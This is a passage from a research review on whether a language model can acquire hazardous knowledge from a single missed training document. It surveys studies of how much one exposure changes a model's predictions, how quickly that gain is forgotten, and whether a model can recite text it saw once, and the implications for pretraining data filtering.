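# Can a language model acquire hazardous knowledge from a single training document?

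## What it means to learn something from one document

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the program over an enormous collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so some of it covers subjects that a developer may want to keep out of a model, such as the science behind biological weapons. Developers can search for such documents and remove them before training, but in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents the search will miss some. How thorough the search has to be depends on how much a model can learn from the documents it misses. In the extreme case, it misses one document, and training uses that document once.

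### How a model learns from text

Models handle text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is an exercise in guessing the next token. The model starts with random weights. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training program checks this forecast against the token that really comes next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, expresses the error at each position as a "surprisal", −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true token. The loss is the average surprisal over a passage of T tokens:

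loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a web page about an invented town contains the sentence "The architect of Harrowmere's stone bridge was Ilse Varnholt". A model with no information about Harrowmere might give "Ilse" a probability of 1 in 4,096 at that point, which is a surprisal of 12 bits. If training on the page raises the probability to 1 in 2,048, the surprisal drops to 11 bits. The page has measurably changed the model's prediction, but the model will almost certainly give some other name when asked who the architect was.

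The change happens through a gradient step. The training program calculates which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. A setting called the learning rate controls how far they move. Each step averages the effects of many passages in a batch, so a single document contributes only a small part of the update. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used batches of 2,048 and 128 sequences. A document that fills one sequence contributes about a two-thousandth of the average in the larger batch.

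Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, let researchers compare the same model just before and just after it trains on a given text. Chang and colleagues used checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate states. They chose three, saved after the model had processed about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restarted training from each one, inserted invented passages into the batches, and tested the model after every step.

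Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller, deliberately chosen dataset. *SoK*, a survey of memorization (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), describes the usual version, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses so that it behaves as an assistant. Someone who wants to add knowledge to a model can also fine-tune it on plain documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 550 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million in batches of 16 sequences. One text among 16 affects a training step far more than one among 2,048, though the learning rate also matters.

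### Four situations that "a single document" can describe

1. The Harrowmere page appears once in the pretraining data, nothing else in the data repeats or rewords it, and one training step uses it.
2. The same page appears at many web addresses, or training runs over the data several times, so the model trains on identical wording again and again.
3. Other pages state the same fact differently: a travel guide, a local history, an encyclopedia entry copied with small edits. Each is one document to the person who finds it, but the model trains on the fact several times.
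4. Someone takes a finished model and fine-tunes it on the Harrowmere page alone, perhaps for many steps in a row.

The strict question is whether a model can learn an item from a text it sees once, with no copies or paraphrases anywhere else. Such a text gives the model one exposure, meaning one use of a text containing the item in a training step. The other situations are easier for the model, and a positive result in any of them leaves the strict question open. If a model can name Varnholt after fifty passes over the page, that is little evidence that it could learn the name from a single pass over a page that a filter missed.

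Chang and colleagues deliberately separated three of these situations. They inserted a passage once in one condition, the identical passage ten times at intervals of 100 steps in another, and a new paraphrase on each of ten occasions in a third. Few studies of real web data can separate these situations as well, because nobody can easily confirm that a fact has only one source among hundreds of millions of pages. Even the number of times a model trains on a document can be unclear. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data to make up for the tokens they had removed, so some documents that appeared once in the collection were used twice in training.

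Definitions in the memorization literature do not settle the matter either. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists k-eidetic memorization, in which a string counts as memorized if it appears in no more than k training examples and someone can get the model to produce it. With k set to 1, this comes close to the strict sense, but it counts copies of a string, and a fact in a string that occurs once can also appear in twenty paraphrases.

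### Three depths of learning

The shallowest form of learning is verbatim memorization, in which the model can reproduce a training passage word for word. For example, a tester types "The architect of Harrowmere's stone" and checks whether the model continues with exactly "bridge was Ilse Varnholt". Getting such a passage out of a model is called extraction. Xiong and colleagues distinguish a tester who has the training text and supplies its opening from an outsider who has to find a working prompt without it. The outsider's task is harder. A model could pass either test without being able to do anything else with the sentence.

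Fact recall is more demanding because the model has to answer correctly from its weights when the question uses different words from the source, for example "Who drew up the plans for the old river crossing in Harrowmere?" The model has to retrieve the information from a cue that the page didn't provide.

Capability means combining and applying knowledge to carry out a task. If the town council asked for a maintenance plan, a useful answer might need the fact that Varnholt designed the bridge, the fact from another source that Varnholt always built on timber piles, and the general engineering knowledge that such piles rot when the water level falls and air reaches them. The model should then conclude that somebody ought to inspect the foundations after a dry summer. The Harrowmere page supplies only the designer's name, which is of no practical use without the other knowledge.

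Chang and colleagues tested similar levels of difficulty using invented passages, one of which describes a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. For each passage, they wrote probes that repeat a sentence exactly, probes that paraphrase it, and probes that require combining several of the passage's sentences. They then recorded the probability the model gave to the key phrase, a measure that detects changes far too small to produce a correct answer. Even the hardest probes fall well short of testing capability as defined above, because everything needed is in one short passage.

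Tests like these can underestimate or overestimate what a model has stored. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a test based on a model's output underestimates what the weights contain, since a better prompt might bring out more. A correct answer also does not prove that the model stored it, because the model may have inferred it. For example, if the training data state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at a certain university, a model may work out where A studies even if no document says so. Invented names such as "Ilse Varnholt" deal with this second problem fairly well, because a model cannot infer them from other facts.

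Facts and skills also seem to depend on training data in different ways. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compared the outputs of Pythia, a family of small research models now several years old, with their training data. Factual question answering depended most on memorized material, and this dependence grew with model size. In translation and mathematical reasoning, the larger models produced more novel output. If this pattern holds, removing a document is more likely to make a model lose a particular fact than a general skill, which it may be able to learn from other material.

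### Why researchers test with stand-ins

Almost no public research measures dangerous knowledge directly, because a public test made of real weapons information would reveal that information to anyone who read it. Most research groups can also only afford to pretrain small models, which are too weak to do anything dangerous even when their data is unfiltered. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this weakness as their reason for trying to remove medical knowledge instead. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also target medical knowledge, in models of up to a billion parameters. Medicine is full of specific facts, small models make measurable progress in it, and it is closely related to biology. That relation matters because a developer wants the model to lack knowledge of the target domain, here medicine, but keep knowledge of the retained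 domain, here biology and everything else.

Both studies use held-out loss, the average surprisal on text that the model did not train on, as a stand-in for capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for comparing companies' models by a measure equivalent to loss and using it to inform shared safety standards. Loss is sensitive and takes little compute to measure, but a model that predicts medical articles slightly better is not necessarily better at practising medicine. Rathi and Radford also saw that loss could favour one of their own methods, which changes how the loss on medical tokens enters training, so they tested their largest models with multiple-choice exams and open-ended questions too.

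The usual proxy for weapons-related knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had specialists write four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is part of something hazardous, and reviewers removed whatever they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, but the figures in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, add up to 3,668 (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry). To check whether scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of the hazardous material, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld set as on the public one, both before and after an attempt to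 remove the knowledge. This is reasonable support for the proxy, though it compares one set of multiple-choice questions with another.

A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help because, as Li and colleagues cautioned from the start, it may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar caution about its chemistry results. High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four models that scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%.

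O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the multiple-choice test. They trained their own unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so it barely beat that rule. They therefore put more weight on 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and on a version of the test that scores each answer separately.

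WMDP is also too coarse to show whether a model learned one answer from one document. One biology question is worth about 0.08 of a percentage point, and the margins of error in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* are around two points. An argument about one dangerous document has to combine evidence about single exposures, which must come from invented or carefully tracked facts, with evidence about hazardous domains, which must come from proxies such as WMDP and medicine.

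### The worry about missed documents

Developers can limit a model's knowledge or outputs in three main ways. Pretraining filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the data before training begins. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in place.

Whether a model can learn from a single document matters most for filtering. A filter that catches 99% of 20,000 documents on a target domain still leaves 200. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Filtering* that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer examples to learn the same thing, so "even small amounts of mislabeled content could give rise to dangerous capabilities". Rathi and Radford similarly write that a sample-efficient model might learn from "just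 a few mislabeled examples". They also cite GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English pages, a few of which contained scraps of French. Its developers could get some basic French out of it.

The argument holds only if larger models learn more from each exposure and if what they learn from a handful of documents amounts to capability, the deepest of the three levels, rather than a recited sentence or an isolated fact. In that case, a catch rate that is good enough for today's model may be too low for the next one. The models in the filtering experiments described here have at most 6.9 billion parameters, and commercial models are improving quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through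 2025. A falling loss alone doesn't show whether newer models learn more from each document or just train on more documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say it is unclear whether larger, more sample-efficient models will need more extensive filtering.

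## How one exposure changes a model and how the change fades

After a language model trains on a passage once, it assigns slightly higher probability to the statements in it, but much of that gain fades as the model trains on other text. Chang and colleagues measured both effects by inserting invented passages into OLMo's pretraining data.

### Measuring the gain and the loss

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that do not exist. They assigned forty descriptions to each of three conditions: a single appearance, ten identical copies and ten paraphrases. Each description came with fifteen probes, five each to test repetition, paraphrase and combination.

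Each passage took up the front of one training sequence, and ordinary text filled the rest. Each sequence held 2,048 tokens, and a full batch held about 4.2 million. Chang and colleagues also restored OLMo's original data order, learning rates and optimizer state (the optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). The setup therefore closely resembles a real training run in which a filter misses a document. After the 1,000 steps in which the repeated passages appeared, training continued for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text alone so the researchers could watch the models forget.

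The probes measure log probability, which is surprisal with the sign reversed, so a higher value means a better prediction. The value keeps rising for several steps after an exposure because OLMo's optimizer has momentum, so each update also includes a fading share of earlier gradients. A passage's share shrinks by a tenth at each step, to about 0.5% of its starting size after 50 steps. Chang and colleagues therefore took the highest log probability in the 50 steps after an exposure as its peak.

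They defined two quantities from these measurements. Effectivity is the rise that an exposure produces:

effectivity = log p(at the peak) − log p(just before the exposure)

Retainability, R, is the share of the rise that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [log p(t steps after the last peak) − log p(before the first exposure)] / [log p(at the last peak) − log p(before the first exposure)]

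An R of 1 means the model still has the whole gain, and an R of 0 means its prediction is back to what it was before the model trained on the passage. For a passage that appeared ten times, the gain is the total from all ten exposures.

### What one exposure adds

The log probability that the 7-billion-parameter model assigned to all three kinds of probe rose immediately after it trained on a passage, then declined. The rise was largest for sentences in their original wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for probes that combined several sentences. The first exposure to a passage tended to produce the largest rise, and later ones added roughly constant amounts. A document that appears only once therefore has its full initial effect, but no later exposures add to it.

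Identical copies produced larger rises than paraphrases on every kind of probe, but the models forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions had reached similar levels. Paraphrasing also nearly eliminated the difference between probes that repeated a sentence and probes that reworded it. In later work on fine-tuning, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeated statements of a fact with varied examples, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained on repeated statements often gave roughly correct answers, but did worse under strict grading when a question required them to apply a fact or combine it with others. Several differently worded pages about Harrowmere's bridge would probably be more useful to a model than the same number of copies of one page.

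At the same initial learning rate, the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model did. This supports the concern that larger models need fewer documents, though two small models are not enough to establish how far the trend continues. The early, middle and late pretraining checkpoints gained about equally from a new passage, including when Chang and colleagues gave all three the same constant learning rate.

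An older experiment seems to conflict with this finding. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught groups of facts in repeated cycles to BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. Models with random starting weights forgot each group when they were taught the next, while pretrained models gradually retained them all, and longer pretraining improved retention. However, this experiment compared models with little or no pretraining and measured memory over many repetitions, whereas Chang and colleagues measured the immediate gain in models that had already processed at least 168 billion tokens. Even among those models, the earliest 1-billion-parameter checkpoint behaved erratically, so a model may need some minimum of pretraining before it can acquire facts steadily.

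### How quickly the gain fades

Retainability fell in a nearly straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The equation is logarithmic, although they call it a power law. With each tenfold increase in elapsed time, the model loses the same share of its original gain. This share, the decay constant a, ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 in the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the checkpoint, the kind of probe and whether the ten exposures were identical or paraphrased. Gains were smallest on the probes that combined sentences, but those gains mostly faded the slowest.

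The base of the logarithm makes a large difference here, and the paper writes only "log". Its appendix provides a way to check. For each fitted line, it lists the point at which retainability would reach zero, in units of "log(Tokens)". One of these values is 11.02, for original-wording probes at the middle checkpoint after ten identical exposures. As a natural logarithm, that would mean about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single batch, although the models kept part of their gains for more than a thousand batches. In base 10 it means about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The decay constant for the same case is 0.25, which gives:

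R(t) ≈ 0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t)

| Steps since the last peak | Tokens processed since then | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% (projected) |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% (projected) |

The model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. These figures are for a passage that appeared ten times. Chang and colleagues give no decay constants for passages that appeared once, so applying the formula to a single document means assuming its smaller gain fades at the same rate.

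When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure to the repeated passages had a stronger effect, but the models forgot them sooner. The decay constants rose to between 0.24 and 0.32. For the case in the table, the projected zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion. Much of that drop occurred because each step covered a sixteenth as much text. Measured in steps, the zero point fell from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

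### The proposed learnability threshold

Chang and colleagues infer from these projections a learnability threshold, the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. If the next exposure comes before the last gain has disappeared, the gains add up until the model can produce the answer. If the interval is longer, each gain disappears before the next exposure, no matter how long training lasts. This could explain why models know popular facts better than obscure ones. It could also explain why models benefit from larger datasets even though they don't learn more from each exposure, since a larger and more varied dataset may repeat more facts often enough for the model to learn them.

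If a document has no copies or paraphrases, the model sees its content only once. Suppose a training run lasts 15 trillion tokens and the gain from one exposure disappears after 105 billion. Only such documents in the last 0.7% of the run would then leave any trace in the finished model.

That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Chang and colleagues followed forgetting for about 1,500 steps, but the projected zero point is nearly 17 times further out. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the zero point. The projections for the 7-billion-parameter model range from about 70 billion tokens to more than 1.1 trillion. The line also cannot continue downwards forever, because a value below zero would mean that training on a passage had made its contents less probable than before. The real curve could flatten out and leave a small permanent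 gain. Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies with the kind of fact, for instance with how many related facts the data contain.

The same projections suggest that larger models retain a gain for longer. For original-wording probes at the middle and late checkpoints, the gain is projected to reach zero after 13 to 60 billion tokens in the 1-billion-parameter model, and after 105 billion to 1.1 trillion in the larger one. If this holds at greater scale, a threshold measured on a small model would understate the risk for a large one.

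### When a small gain changes an answer

Chang and colleagues recorded probabilities but did not test what the models would write in reply to a question. To see why this distinction matters, suppose that one exposure raises the natural log probability of an answer by 0.5. This multiplies the probability by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

- An answer that starts at 1 in 10,000 rises to about 1 in 6,100. The model will still almost never give it.
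- An answer that starts at 40% rises to about 66%. If a wrong answer was ahead with 55%, it can now have at most 34%, so the model's preferred answer changes.

It would take 17 such rises, with no forgetting in between, to bring the first answer to 50%. One exposure therefore matters most when the model already almost knows the answer. If a developer's filter misses a page, the harm from that page depends partly on what the model learns from the rest of the data.

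Researchers can look for facts in this borderline state by sampling many answers from the model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) defines latent knowledge as information that appears in such samples but is not reliably the model's single most likely answer. The study uses survival analysis, a statistical method for analyzing the time until an event, to examine how soon a model acquires each fact during fine-tuning. This approach reflects a practical difference between strengthening a fact the model has partly stored and teaching it one it lacks.

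Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that models predicted a test's solutions better after far less exposure to the test than they needed to write better solutions themselves. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. Almost all the models trained with a single copy predicted the solutions better than models trained without the test would even with unlimited computing power, according to the fitted trend. When the models had to write out solutions themselves, their scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and jumped only at around a hundred. The scores also fell back to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

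Each problem appears once in a single copy of the test, so the result approximates the average effect of one exposure across 5,000 problems. However, the model's predictions may have improved partly because the solutions share a style. The conditions also favoured memorization. One copy of the test made up between 0.02% and 0.2% of the training data, a far larger share than a single web page would have, and the training runs used at most about 7 billion tokens, which left little time for forgetting.

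### How a new text affects related predictions

An exposure can also change predictions about subjects the text never mentions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each containing a keyword such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One fanciful text about hurricanes ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

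Sun and colleagues measured priming by how many times more probable the keyword became, on average, after unrelated sentence openings on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its original context before training. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 caused clear priming, while more probable ones caused very little. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. To test whether surprise was the cause, the researchers rewrote the texts that had caused the most priming so that they led up to the keyword more gradually. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text.

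The mechanism remains unclear. In PaLM 2, priming and memorization rose together over the first five training steps, but in Gemma and Llama the two did not move together.

These results are consistent with the arithmetic above. An unexpected word starts with a low probability, which can grow many times over and still be too low for the model to produce the word. The changes are also a poor substitute for understanding, since describing sand as vermilion is a mistake. Sun and colleagues used much heavier exposure than a missed document would provide. They usually put a text in one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 steps in a row. When they spaced the presentations 20 steps apart, the relationship between surprise and priming was visible after three presentations.

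### Single exposures in complete training runs

Chang and colleagues studied short stretches of training. Later researchers have inserted texts into complete pretraining runs, which lets them test what the finished model retains.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, asked how often a fact must appear in training for a model to retain it. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens and inserted paraphrases of four of Chang and colleagues' fictional texts. A program adjusted the number of exposures during training. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to a small set of questions. It inserted more paraphrases if that probability was below a target that rose on a planned schedule, and fewer if it was above.

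By the end, the program had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. If a paraphrase is around 500 tokens long, the model trained on paraphrases of each text about 13,000 times. The minimum a model needs is lower, because the program spread the exposures over the whole run to follow the planned line, and the model had time to forget the early ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that paraphrases written by a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, may be less informative than natural documents. For comparison, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that multiple-choice accuracy on fictional facts levelled off at around 1,000 exposures in models with 360 million parameters.

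The same training run included a smaller experiment on texts that appeared only once. Some carried a marker, either a rare token at the end or a faint pattern of noise in the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Bordt and Pawelczyk could statistically detect traces of both markers, and the noise was easier to detect. A test based on the model's loss could not distinguish ordinary, unmarked conversations the model had trained on from those it had not.

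Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more direct test in *Hubble*. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting these texts, they removed 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. On three tests, the models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on questions that had appeared once than models trained without the inserted texts did. One of these tests was PopQA, which requires the model to write a short factual answer. One exposure can therefore correct some of a model's wrong answers.

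Two details limit what this result shows. First, the inserted text was the test question with its answer, so the model did not have to recognize the fact in new words. When Wei and colleagues instead inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models failed to answer the originals. Second, PopQA asks about real people and things, and the researchers removed only matching text, not every other mention of the same facts. Some of the improvement may therefore involve answers the models had already nearly learned.

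One exposure to an individual text was almost undetectable. Wei and colleagues tried four standard methods for telling whether a text was in the training data of their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. They scored each method by how often it ranked an inserted text above one left out of training, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores were between 0.52 and 0.58 for texts that appeared once and nearly perfect for texts that appeared 64 times. A slight shift can raise the average over thousands of questions without being noticeable in any one of them.

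The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models from the same number of copies, which extends Chang and colleagues' finding on model size. But on nearly every task, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies when the same texts were spread through 500 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion. Commercial models are larger than Wei and colleagues' models but also train on far more text, and these experiments do not show which effect would be stronger at that scale.

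Wei and colleagues also tested forgetting over a much longer period than Chang and colleagues could. They trained more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one part of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, even though many had appeared repeatedly. At least 75 billion tokens of other text had followed. Chang and colleagues had projected that the effect of an exposure on a model of that size would reach zero after 13 to 60 billion tokens. The two groups used different data and training settings, so the agreement is only rough, but it makes the projection more believable for small models.

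Models retained more from texts that appeared only in the last quarter of training than from texts spread over the whole run. *LMEnt* (2025) found a similar pattern for real facts in a 1-billion-parameter model. The model learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, but it learned the largest share in the final 20,000 steps. The learning rate was lowest in those steps, so larger weight updates cannot explain the result.

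## Whether text seen once can be recited

Reciting a passage is much harder for a model than giving it a slightly higher probability. The model has to get every token right, so the probability of a full recitation is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

P(continuation | opening) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token T)

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, it recites the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. To recite it half the time, it needs a probability of nearly 99% for each token. Wei and colleagues could barely detect a single exposure in a model with 8 billion parameters, so recitation after one exposure seems unlikely. But since 2020, researchers have reported models reciting text that appears in only one training document.

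### Early cases from a single document

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined 1,800 outputs from the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With help from GPT-2's developers, they confirmed that 604 of the outputs contained text copied exactly from the training data. Most of this text was ordinary material such as news, error logs and software licences, but some was random strings of characters that a model could not plausibly produce by chance.

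"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" calls a string k-eidetic memorized if it appears in at most k training examples and is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. The name comes from eidetic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once. However, for GPT-2 an example is a whole web page, so a string that appears a hundred times on one page and nowhere else still has a k of 1.

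GPT-2 was trained many times on each of the nine random strings that Carlini and colleagues list as cases with k = 1. Each string came from a single document, but that document contained it between 10 and 311 times. Training also passed over the data about 12 times, so GPT-2 had to predict the least repeated string about 120 times and the most repeated one about 3,700 times.

One page in the training data listed many web links and repeated some far more often than others, which allowed a more systematic comparison. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the three listed examples that appeared 8 or 17 times. With 12 passes over the data, a link that appeared 33 times was repeated about 400 times in training. A version with 345 million parameters reproduced about half as many links, and the smallest, with 117 million, reproduced none.

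The prompt also greatly affected how much GPT-2 recited. It gave the first 25 digits of π correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159".

Carlini, Lee and colleagues later found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that the amount of text models recite grows log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt, so each doubling of one of these factors adds a roughly constant amount. Larger models also recite more among newer multilingual models. In *Shared Path* (2025), the share of test passages that a model continued exactly for 15 tokens rose from 0.32% at 1.3 billion parameters to 1.56% at 13 billion.

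### A controlled test of one exposure

None of these early results isolates the effect of a single exposure. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tried to isolate it in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, and concluded that reciting a text after one exposure is probably an illusion.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of models whose developers publish the checkpoints and the training data in its original order. They collected 100 passages from web pages newer than the training data and confirmed that none shared more than 50 characters with it. To test a single exposure, they chose 16 passages and restarted training of the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models from a late checkpoint. They inserted a passage into the first batch, then trained on ordinary data for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, they prompted the model with excerpts from the passage and recorded the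 longest continuation it reproduced exactly.

With 128 sequences in each batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited at most 12 ± 3.7 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. Smaller batches produced longer recitations. Recitation peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, which fits the delayed rise and later decay of log probability that Chang and colleagues measured.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the tokens of each passage in random order. The models then recited only 5 ± 1 tokens, regardless of batch size or model size. The shuffled passages have the same words but almost no predictable structure, so the difference suggests that much of what the models appeared to recite from the original passages came from a general knowledge of English. The 12-token score is also the best result from many different openings, so some of those tokens may be lucky guesses.

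A model that recites a text seems to store some of it and fill in the rest as it would in any other text. In an experiment that supports this, Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained small Pythia models on passages inserted into their data, until the models could recite long stretches. A matching model trained on the same data without those passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens.

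The conditions of the one-exposure test favoured memorization in two ways:

- Each training step averaged over about 29,000 tokens. A step in Pythia's real pretraining covers about 2.1 million, so the inserted passage had roughly 73 times as large a share of the update.
- The learning rate was about twice as high as it had been at that point in pretraining.

Huang and colleagues therefore consider it extremely unlikely that a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters could recite an arbitrary passage after one exposure in normal pretraining. Rare exceptions are still possible, since an average over 16 passages can hide them. GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on other text, even though it had memorized particular strings perfectly.

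Their other results suggest caution about larger models. After 20 exposures, the 2.8-billion-parameter model recited longer stretches than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Later checkpoints of the same model also recited more than earlier ones. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that early and late checkpoints gained about equally from an exposure. A better model starts with higher probabilities for ordinary text, so an equal gain can be enough to make the correct token the most probable one.

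### Four kinds of text that only seem memorized

Huang and colleagues also investigated why models seem to memorize many real training texts from a single copy. They sampled a million training sequences and found about 9,000 that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could continue exactly for at least 32 tokens. For 2,500 of these, they estimated how often an extract from the sequence appeared in the training data. For 94% of the 2,500, the estimated rate was at least once in every 5 million sequences, or about 20 times in the whole dataset.

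That left 6% that appeared to be rare. The researchers read these by hand and found four patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Why a model can produce the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The format is standard and the prompt supplies the variable part | Program code that reuses a name from the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | The text is a common one with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A Bible passage with the verse numbers in the middle of the text |
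| Induction | 17% | The text repeats itself or follows a simple rule | A table in which each number is one higher than the last |
| Composition | 8% | The text joins familiar pieces in a way that the prompt makes clear | A list of enzyme abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

In some of these cases, the model had trained on many near-copies that had not been counted. In others, it had not memorized the passage, since a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it could already produce it or something very close to it.

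### Why exact counts are misleading

Both problems affect any study that looks for recited text and then counts its copies. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how much an exact count can miss. It uses a public index that returns the number of times any string appears in the training data of Pythia and OLMo 2. The index treats a copy as a different string if it has a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place, so a 140-word paragraph from a famous novel typically has a count of zero, although the data certainly contain many copies of the book.

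He also changed one word in each of twelve famous lines, trying to create sentences that the models had never been trained on, but other people had already written two of the altered lines. A count of one therefore means at least one, and the true number of similar texts may be far higher.

Counting also cannot show whether a model would have produced the text anyway. To find that out, researchers need a comparison:

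effect of one exposure = share recited after training on the text once − share recited after training without it

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often models can recite text that was deleted from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and listed the training sequences for which each model, given the first 25 tokens, could recite the next 25. The list for a model with 1.6 billion parameters had 151,598 entries. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still recite up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

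Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of these survivors and found near-copies of every one in the original data. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the share of target sequences that the new models could recite fell to about 1%. Most of those were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sign that the models had invented a passage that happened to match a deleted one.

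Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the test in the same training run as their experiments on fictional facts. They chose 1,000 sequences that the original 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could recite. They replaced every passage in the training data that contained an exact copy of one, and checked that none of their other experiments put the sequences back. The finished model recited 74.4% of the sequences.

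Many of the texts that Bordt and Pawelczyk found this way were licences and standard website text, including an advertisement for a family history service. Such texts circulate in many slightly different versions, which probably explains why the figure is higher than 40%. The figure does not apply to web pages in general, because Bordt and Pawelczyk selected sequences that a model had already recited.

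That selection occurs when someone notices a model reciting a passage and then looks up its count. If a model can recite three-quarters of such passages with a count of zero, a count of one is very weak evidence that it learned the passage from that copy. The same result suggests that filtering out every exact copy of a page may do little if slightly altered versions remain.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

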